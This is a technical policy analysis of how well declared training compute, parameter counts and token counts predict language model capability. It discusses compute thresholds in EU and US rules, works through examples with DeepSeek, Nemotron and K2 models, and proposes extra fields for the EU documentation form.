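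Models from the same developer also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Where the expected score is 50%, the model at the 10th percentile would score roughly 35% and the one at the 90th roughly 65%. So even a regulator that knew a model's compute, developer and release date would need a range of about 30 points to cover the scores of four models in five. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency gap was 186 times.

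Compute predicts capability much better when models differ in it by a very large amount. The top-scoring model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top-scoring model at the start. For such models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. A compute threshold can therefore separate the most advanced models from most of the small ones, even though compute predicts individual scores poorly.

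Another approach is to predict the highest score a model could plausibly reach, which may be more useful than the most likely score to a regulator concerned with danger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this using about 5,000 existing results and new tests of about 2,400 more open models. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a curve that 98% of models should fall below, given the compute used in their main training run. At 10^24 FLOP, this upper limit is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

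They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still worked for the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated score limit on the hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data.

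Accounting for compute made the upper limits only modestly more accurate. The share of new models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so the results don't show how well the curves would work for a training run larger than any before it. The EU's cumulative compute total is also the wrong input for the curves, because it covers more than the main training run.

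### How quickly a formula goes out of date

A formula fitted to last year's models will usually underestimate what this year's models can do, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only improvements to the main training run, not fine-tuning or better prompting.

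Ho, Denain and colleagues later estimated progress in benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three Llama families to measure how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. The slope averaged 0.168 units of capability per unit of the natural log of compute. At constant compute, capability among the leading models rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

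The result depends heavily on the slope. The first two Llama families gave factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 from the length of tasks AI agents can complete. This figure includes fine-tuning and other later training, but its slope comes from only two model families.

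| Study | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | loss on standard texts | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmark scale | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | length of tasks agents complete | 3.5 times | slope from two model families |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 3.5 times | converted from 7.5 times over about 19 months |

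The figure from Mertens and colleagues covers only progress that developers shared. In their data, a model that would have scored 50% with early-2023 methods would have scored about 67% with late-2024 methods and the same compute. That gain of about 17 points is larger than any of the average errors Liu and colleagues found with parameters and tokens. A regulator would therefore have to refit its formula at least once a year with new data from developers.

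Progress may vary with scale, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed recent improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the remaining gain appeared to come from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grew with compute. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argued that the 22,000-fold estimate could be about ten times too high.

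Mertens and colleagues nevertheless found rapid progress in small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. This is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who mainly tested changes to architecture and training procedure, because a released model can also benefit from better data, fine-tuning and the output of larger models. The results of Mertens and colleagues are more relevant for forecasting the scores of released models.

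### Reinforcement learning and inference

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested a simple forecast on past data. Extending the trend in leading models' capability from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They attribute the shortfall to reasoning models, which developers train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They chose that starting date as a hard test because these models were just appearing, so the small error is somewhat encouraging. But the forecast covered the whole field and didn't use facts about any one model's training.

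There is little evidence on how well training facts predict the capability of individual reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded these models because their inference compute was unknown. Zhang and colleagues included recent open models that were trained further after the main run, but related their scores only to the main run's compute. None of these studies tested whether a separate figure for reinforcement learning compute would improve forecasts.

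Inference also makes capability harder to predict, because the same model can score higher if it has more computing time. It can, for instance, write out a longer chain of reasoning or produce many answers from which the user's software picks the best. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods add capability after training. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), they could raise a model below a compute threshold to the level of models above it.

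According to the same analysis, however, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use the extra compute. Still, forecasters have to state how much inference compute they assume. Lawmakers would have trouble adding inference compute to a threshold, since whether a model was covered would then depend on how people used it.

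### The dispute over compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it with little effort before training, and cloud companies can help check it without seeing the model's design. A developer using a given method can't reduce compute to avoid the rules without also making the model weaker. A compute threshold spares most small developers, who can't afford training runs that large.

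Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use compute thresholds only to select models for notification and testing, and to base most safety measures on the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to determine which online platforms must assess their risks.

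In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that current thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and argued that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Hooker also observed that no model then in use met the criteria in the US executive order, which suggested that the order was based more on beliefs about future models than on evidence of harm from existing ones.

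Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had neglected a threshold's use as a filter and misdescribed the existing rules. Their reply is convincing for the EU, where crossing 10^25 FLOP leads to evaluation and creates only a presumption of systemic risk. But later research supports Hooker on how well compute predicts capability. With a 41-fold difference in efficiency, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match another from the same developer trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and only the second would be above the EU's threshold.

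Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, 14%. That recommendation is harder to justify now that DeepSeek-R1 has exceeded that share, with about 20% of its compute used after the main run. They also acknowledged that improvements after the main run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and they relied on testing to detect the effect.

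Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker headed, turned the essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*. The primer recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. The European Commission has since issued counting rules but has not adopted a changing threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. With a fixed threshold, regulators would have to spread their attention over more models each year, many of them well behind the leaders.

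Researchers still disagreed about compute thresholds in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, finds "a clear lack of consensus" and proposes research on thresholds that combine compute with evaluation results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using compute as the sole criterion but accepts it as an easily applied first screen. One of its objections is that compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, which also affects the risk.

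*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a first screen would miss some models, such as distilled and fine-tuned ones. A combined threshold would catch these only if regulators also tested some models below the compute limit. Regulators would need another basis for choosing which ones to test, such as the number of users or unusually high scores on public benchmarks.

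## A prediction attempted from the declared fields

The table compares what each rule requires. "None" means a developer doesn't have to give the item, though the developer may volunteer it or an official may ask for it.

| Rule | Compute | Parameters | Data | Capability results | Time | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and proposed rule of 2024 (rescinded; never adopted) | only that a run is above 10^26 | none | none | red-team results | quarterly, up to six months before training | Bureau of Industry and Security |
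| EU notice, above 10^25 | two significant figures | none | none | none, unless the provider contests its status | usually around the start of training | European Commission |
| EU Model Documentation Form | two significant figures | total, to two significant figures | dataset size, to two significant figures | none | ready at release, sent on request | AI Office; coarser figures for others |
| EU Model Report, above 10^25 | none | none | general description | all relevant evaluation results | around release | AI Office |
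| EU public summary | none | none | one of three ranges | none | at release | public |
| California's SB 53 report, above 10^26 (New York and Illinois similar from 2027) | none | none | none | summary of risk assessments | at release | public |
| California's SB 53, internal use | none | none | none | summary of risk assessments | every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| California's AB 2013 | none | none | number of data points, as a range if preferred | none | before release | public |

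Only the EU form collects compute, parameters and data as numbers, so it is the best starting point for a prediction. The 2024 US proposal had better timing, because its preamble in the Federal Register said the government needed information about "the characteristics of dual-use foundation models under development". However, the bureau never listed the figures it wanted.

### Two models with similar compute

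The European Commission's guidelines on compute include two small dense language models that suit a first test. The table applies the refitted scaling law from the first section to them.

| | Model C | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
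| Parameter penalty | 0.427 | 0.256 |
| Data penalty | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Predicted loss | 2.27 | 2.11 |

An official who had only the compute figures could not tell these models apart. With the permitted 30% error, Model C's compute could be anywhere from 9.1 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a range that includes Model G's. Their predicted losses differ by 0.16, but Model G's extra compute accounts for only about 0.014 of that. The rest comes from how each model's compute is split between parameters and tokens. Model C is so small that, even with unlimited text, the scaling law predicts its loss would not fall below 2.24.

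The two losses are uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, and Model C's run was 72 times that length. The faulty constants they originally printed give a rough idea of how much the losses depend on the fit. With those constants, the law predicts 2.18 for Model C and 2.04 for Model G, so both losses change by 0.07 to 0.09 while the gap between them stays almost the same.

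Repeated data is a bigger problem. Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of text and ran them through the model 164 times, but the scaling law assumes that every token is new. If the repeats had taught the model nothing, its predicted loss would be 2.31, which is worse than Model C's. The true value is probably between 2.11 and 2.31, though heavy repetition can also harm a model by making it memorise its training text. So an official couldn't rank the two models without knowing how much Model G learned from the repeats, which may also depend on its architecture. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, but its largest models have 1 billion active parameters, and the size of the effect could differ in frontier models.

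The documentation form doesn't include the number of passes over the training data, so the 6ND shortcut gives only the compute for one pass, which is 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP for Model G. But the provider also declares its compute, 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the official can divide that by the one-pass figure to estimate the number of passes. The result is about 168, or between 120 and 220 if the declared compute is up to 30% off. This works for a dense model whose developer counts its data in tokens.

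Both models are also far below the threshold for systemic risk, so their declared compute includes no synthetic data generation that could distort the result.

To convert 2.27 and 2.11 into test scores, the official would still need results from similar models by the same developers.

### Total and active parameters

Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models, for which the choice of parameter count matters much more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes two of them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The 6ND shortcut gives:

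- with total parameters, 6 × (1.6 × 10^12) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP;
- with active parameters, 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second estimate is correct. The first is 33 times too high, and would put V4-Pro above California's threshold as well as the EU's.

NVIDIA (2026) gives the same three numbers for Nemotron 3 Ultra in its model card, and the US company Arcee gives them for Trinity Large in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, including a large mixture-of-experts model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers a newer DeepSeek model. For all of them, as for V4-Pro, estimated training compute is above 10^25 FLOP when calculated from total parameters and below it when calculated from active parameters.

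| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens in main run | FLOP from total | FLOP from active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
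| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 5.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 376 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

These figures cover only the main run. V4-Pro's figure is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a small amount of uncounted compute could put the model over. For Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gave a figure about 6% below the detailed count. The same correction would raise V4-Pro's main run to just over 10^25, although V4-Pro uses less compute on long texts and may need a smaller correction. Training on another two trillion tokens after the main run would also take the total over the threshold. V4-Pro's cumulative compute is probably above 10^25 FLOP, but an outsider can't be sure from the published numbers.

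"Total" and "active" parameters also need definitions. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. The table uses 16 billion because the model has to predict every token during training. The model also has a memory module with 196 billion parameters, from which it looks up a few entries at a time. Its total is 552 billion parameters without this module and 748 billion with it.

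Even a dense model's size can be ambiguous. The K2-Horizon model called 3.7B has 3.8 billion parameters without the tables that convert tokens into internal numbers and back, and 5.1 billion with them. The form separates two size ranges at 5 billion, so this model's range depends on whether its developer counts those tables.

### Recovering the active parameters

The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office can work backwards from the compute. If C is the declared compute and D the number of training tokens, then:

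active parameters ≈ C / (6 × D)

For V4-Pro, dividing the compute, 9.7 × 10^24, by 6 × (3.3 × 10^13) gives 49 billion active parameters. With an error of up to 30% in the compute, the estimate would fall between 34 and 64 billion. That is precise enough to distinguish the active parameters from the total of 1.6 trillion.

The calculation overestimates active parameters when the declared compute includes more than the main training run. Suppose DeepSeek declared 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP because it had added 2.3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. With the same number of tokens, the calculation would give 61 billion active parameters, about a quarter too many.

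How much compute a developer has to add to its declared total depends partly on technique, so two developers could use the same amount to train specialist models and declare different totals. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to train the parent models in distillation doesn't count, so DeepSeek could leave out the specialists' training. The K2 team also trained specialists, in five fields, but merged their parameters into its largest model, and compute that went into merged models does count under the guidelines.

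Publishing the training data similarly changes how much compute a developer must count. The K2 team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens and released them, so it can exclude the compute used to generate them. If it had trained the same model but kept the tokens private, it would have had to include that compute. Assuming the model that generated the tokens had 20 billion active parameters, this would have added 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of the compute used in the main training run of the team's largest model.

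The number of passes over the data is a second unknown. If a developer trains on its whole dataset twice, estimating active parameters from compute and dataset size gives twice the true number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that some of the training data was used more than once, so the 45 trillion training tokens exceed the number of tokens in the dataset.

The AI Office can separate the two unknowns with the form's figure for inference compute on a sample task. That figure gives the active parameters, which the Office can then use with the training compute to find the average number of passes.

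The sample task has to suit the model, however. For V4.1-Flash, a task that was mostly reading would give a figure of 8 billion active parameters, and one that was mostly writing would give 16 billion. The estimate also depends on the provider counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. In its published comparison of inference costs, DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half an operation and a 4-bit one as a quarter. The guidelines count all operations equally for training, but the European Commission's form has no such instruction for inference. A provider that copied a weighted figure into the form could make its model look up to four times smaller.

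### Predicting a newer model from two older ones

DeepSeek's reports also allow a small test of predicting scores from compute, because they give base-model scores for V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, all measured with DeepSeek's own evaluation software. An official who had the compute figures for all three models but the scores of only the first two could try to predict the scores of the third. On a logarithmic scale, V4.1-Flash's compute is about 40% of the way from V4-Flash's to V4-Pro's, so the simplest forecast puts its scores 40% of the way between theirs.

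| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Forecast for V4.1-Flash | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning questions) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 74.1 | +3.7 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 92.1 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 | −0.4 |
| MultiLoKo (local knowledge in many languages) | 42.6 | 50.9 | 46.0 | 45.5 | −0.5 |

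AGIEval and C-Eval are weak tests of the method because the two older models score almost the same on them, so any guess between their scores would have been close. The older models differ by at least five points on the other two tests. The forecast is good for MultiLoKo but poor for MMLU-Pro, where V4.1-Flash slightly outscored V4-Pro with less than half the compute. If V4.1-Flash had followed the older models' trend, it would have needed about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to score 74.1, which is 2.6 times what it used.

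Using the scaling law to make the prediction doesn't help. Based on active parameters, it predicts losses of 1.99 for V4-Flash, 1.97 for V4.1-Flash and 1.93 for V4-Pro, which would put V4.1-Flash at 69.5 on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek credits better training data for part of the improvement, and it also changed the architecture. The form covers both changes only through written descriptions.

This was also an easy case. The three models came from one developer within a year, had exact token counts, and were tested with the same software. The official only had to estimate a result between two known ones. To forecast a frontier model, the official would have to extend the trend beyond the largest model with known results.

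The performance of finished models is harder to predict than that of base models. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which used about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, gives comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. Scores also vary with number format. In NVIDIA's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4 in a 16-bit version and 53.9 in a 4-bit version on Terminal Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The form would show the same training compute, parameter count and dataset size for both versions.

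### Compared with a dense model

Two K2-Horizon models allow a closer comparison between architectures, because the team trained them on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which 4.7 billion are active. Training the dense model took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly seven times the mixture-of-experts model's total of about 6.2 × 10^23. Yet *K2-Horizon* reports that the mixture-of-experts model matches the dense one or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark.

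If the official enters active parameters in the scaling law, it predicts a loss of 2.05 for the mixture-of-experts model and 1.95 for the dense one. With total parameters, it predicts 1.95 for both, which fits the benchmark results better. The comparison is imperfect because the mixture-of-experts model also uses two new components that the dense one lacks. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who uses active parameters to calculate compute also needs total parameters to judge what the compute achieved. For V4-Pro, the law predicts 1.93 with active parameters and 1.87 with total parameters, but it was fitted to dense models, so it can't show which is closer.

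### How much precision matters

How exact does a compute figure have to be? The scaling law gives an answer for developers who divide their compute in the best way between parameters and tokens. In that case both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and their sum, the reducible loss, follows:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.178)

A 30% increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 5% (1.3^(−0.178) ≈ 0.954), and a tenfold increase cuts it by about a third (10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66). The last column of the table uses the previous section's separate estimate that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

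| Source of error | Compute too low by a factor of | Change in reducible loss after correction | A predicted score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two significant figures | up to 1.05 | 1% | 50% |
| The Commission's permitted margin | 1.3 | 5% | 52% |
| Rounding to the nearest power of ten | up to 3.2 | 19% | 60% |
| A tenfold error | 10 | 34% | 69% |
| Confusing V4-Pro's active and total parameters | 33 | 46% | 77% |

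The figures given to the AI Office are precise enough for this prediction. National authorities get only a power of ten, and that rounding can shift a predicted score by about ten points. A third significant figure wouldn't improve the prediction, because two models from one developer can differ 41-fold in how efficiently they use compute.

When a developer trains a small model for a long time instead of using the best split between parameters and data, an error in the parameter count affects the predicted loss more than the same error in the token count. Model C has so much data for its size that a tenfold error in its token count would change its predicted loss by at most 0.03, while a tenfold error in its parameter count would change it by at least 0.23.

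### What each recipient could infer

Suppose DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro with one pass over its data and declared only the main run's compute on the EU's form. Some recipients of the form would learn much more than others.

| Recipient | Main figures | Possible inferences |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 1.6 × 10^12 parameters, 3.3 × 10^13 tokens, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, inference figure | 49 billion active parameters, one pass over the data, a loss of roughly 1.87 to 1.93 |
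| National authority | over 1 trillion parameters, 3 × 10^13 tokens, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, inference figure | 49 billion active parameters, about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP if there was one pass |
| Downstream company | over 1 trillion parameters | a minimum size |
| Public, from the EU summary | over 10 trillion text tokens | a minimum amount of data |

The national authority could estimate V4-Pro's training compute better from the other figures it holds than from the compute field, which could be 10^24 or 10^25 depending on how DeepSeek rounded. It would multiply the 49 billion active parameters by 3 × 10^13 tokens and by six. Anyone can download V4-Pro and count its parameters, but people outside government would have no comparable figure for a closed model.

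The US state reports would add nothing here, because the three states' laws apply at 10^26 operations and V4-Pro's main run used about a tenth of that.

The recipients would have more trouble comparing Models C and G. Both fall in the form's range of 500 million to 5 billion parameters, and both used about 10^23 FLOP of compute. The parameter penalty varies from 0.20 to 0.45 within that size range, a wider spread than the gap between the two models' predicted losses. A downstream company would see identical entries for size, but a national authority could still distinguish the models by their inference figures and dataset sizes. The public summary would place them in different ranges for text, showing that Model C had more data but not that it is the smaller model.

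### Fields worth adding

Five additions to the form would have removed most of the guesswork in these examples:

1. **Active parameters.** The provider would give the number for reading and for writing if they differ, and state whether the total includes token tables and memory modules.
2. **Training tokens.** The provider would report the tokens processed in the main run and the average number of passes over the data.
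3. **Compute by stage.** Separate figures for the main run, synthetic data and later training would make it possible to use the 6ND shortcut on the right part of the total.
4. **Data mixture.** Rough percentages for code, mathematics and synthetic text would do, since even a figure to the nearest five points would distinguish a model trained on 5% code from one trained on 30%.
5. **Reference results.** The provider would give the final loss and a few standard benchmark scores for the new model and for two or three smaller or earlier ones, with the same figures for how it trained them.

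The first three take little effort to disclose, because developers need these numbers to plan a training run and several already publish some of them. The fourth takes more work, and a percentage of synthetic text would not show the quality of that text. The K2 team made synthetic text a major part of its training data, while DeepSeek filtered out much model-generated text for V4.1-Flash because it considered such text a hidden form of repetition.

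The reference results would help most, because without them an official can't predict a benchmark score from compute or loss. Developers already have them. The K2 team chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, and DeepSeek planned V4.1-Flash with a series of smaller runs. These results are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so they would have to go only to the AI Office. Even with two reference models, the forecast for V4.1-Flash missed its MMLU-Pro score by nearly four points.

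A provider could include planned values for the first three fields in the notice it sends when it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, and correct them after training. It could also supply the figures during training without waiting for a new form, because the Commission's guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" with the AI Office at that stage. In California, SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to disclose more than its minimum, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. A developer could already add its active parameters and training tokens to a transparency report, though its competitors could read them.
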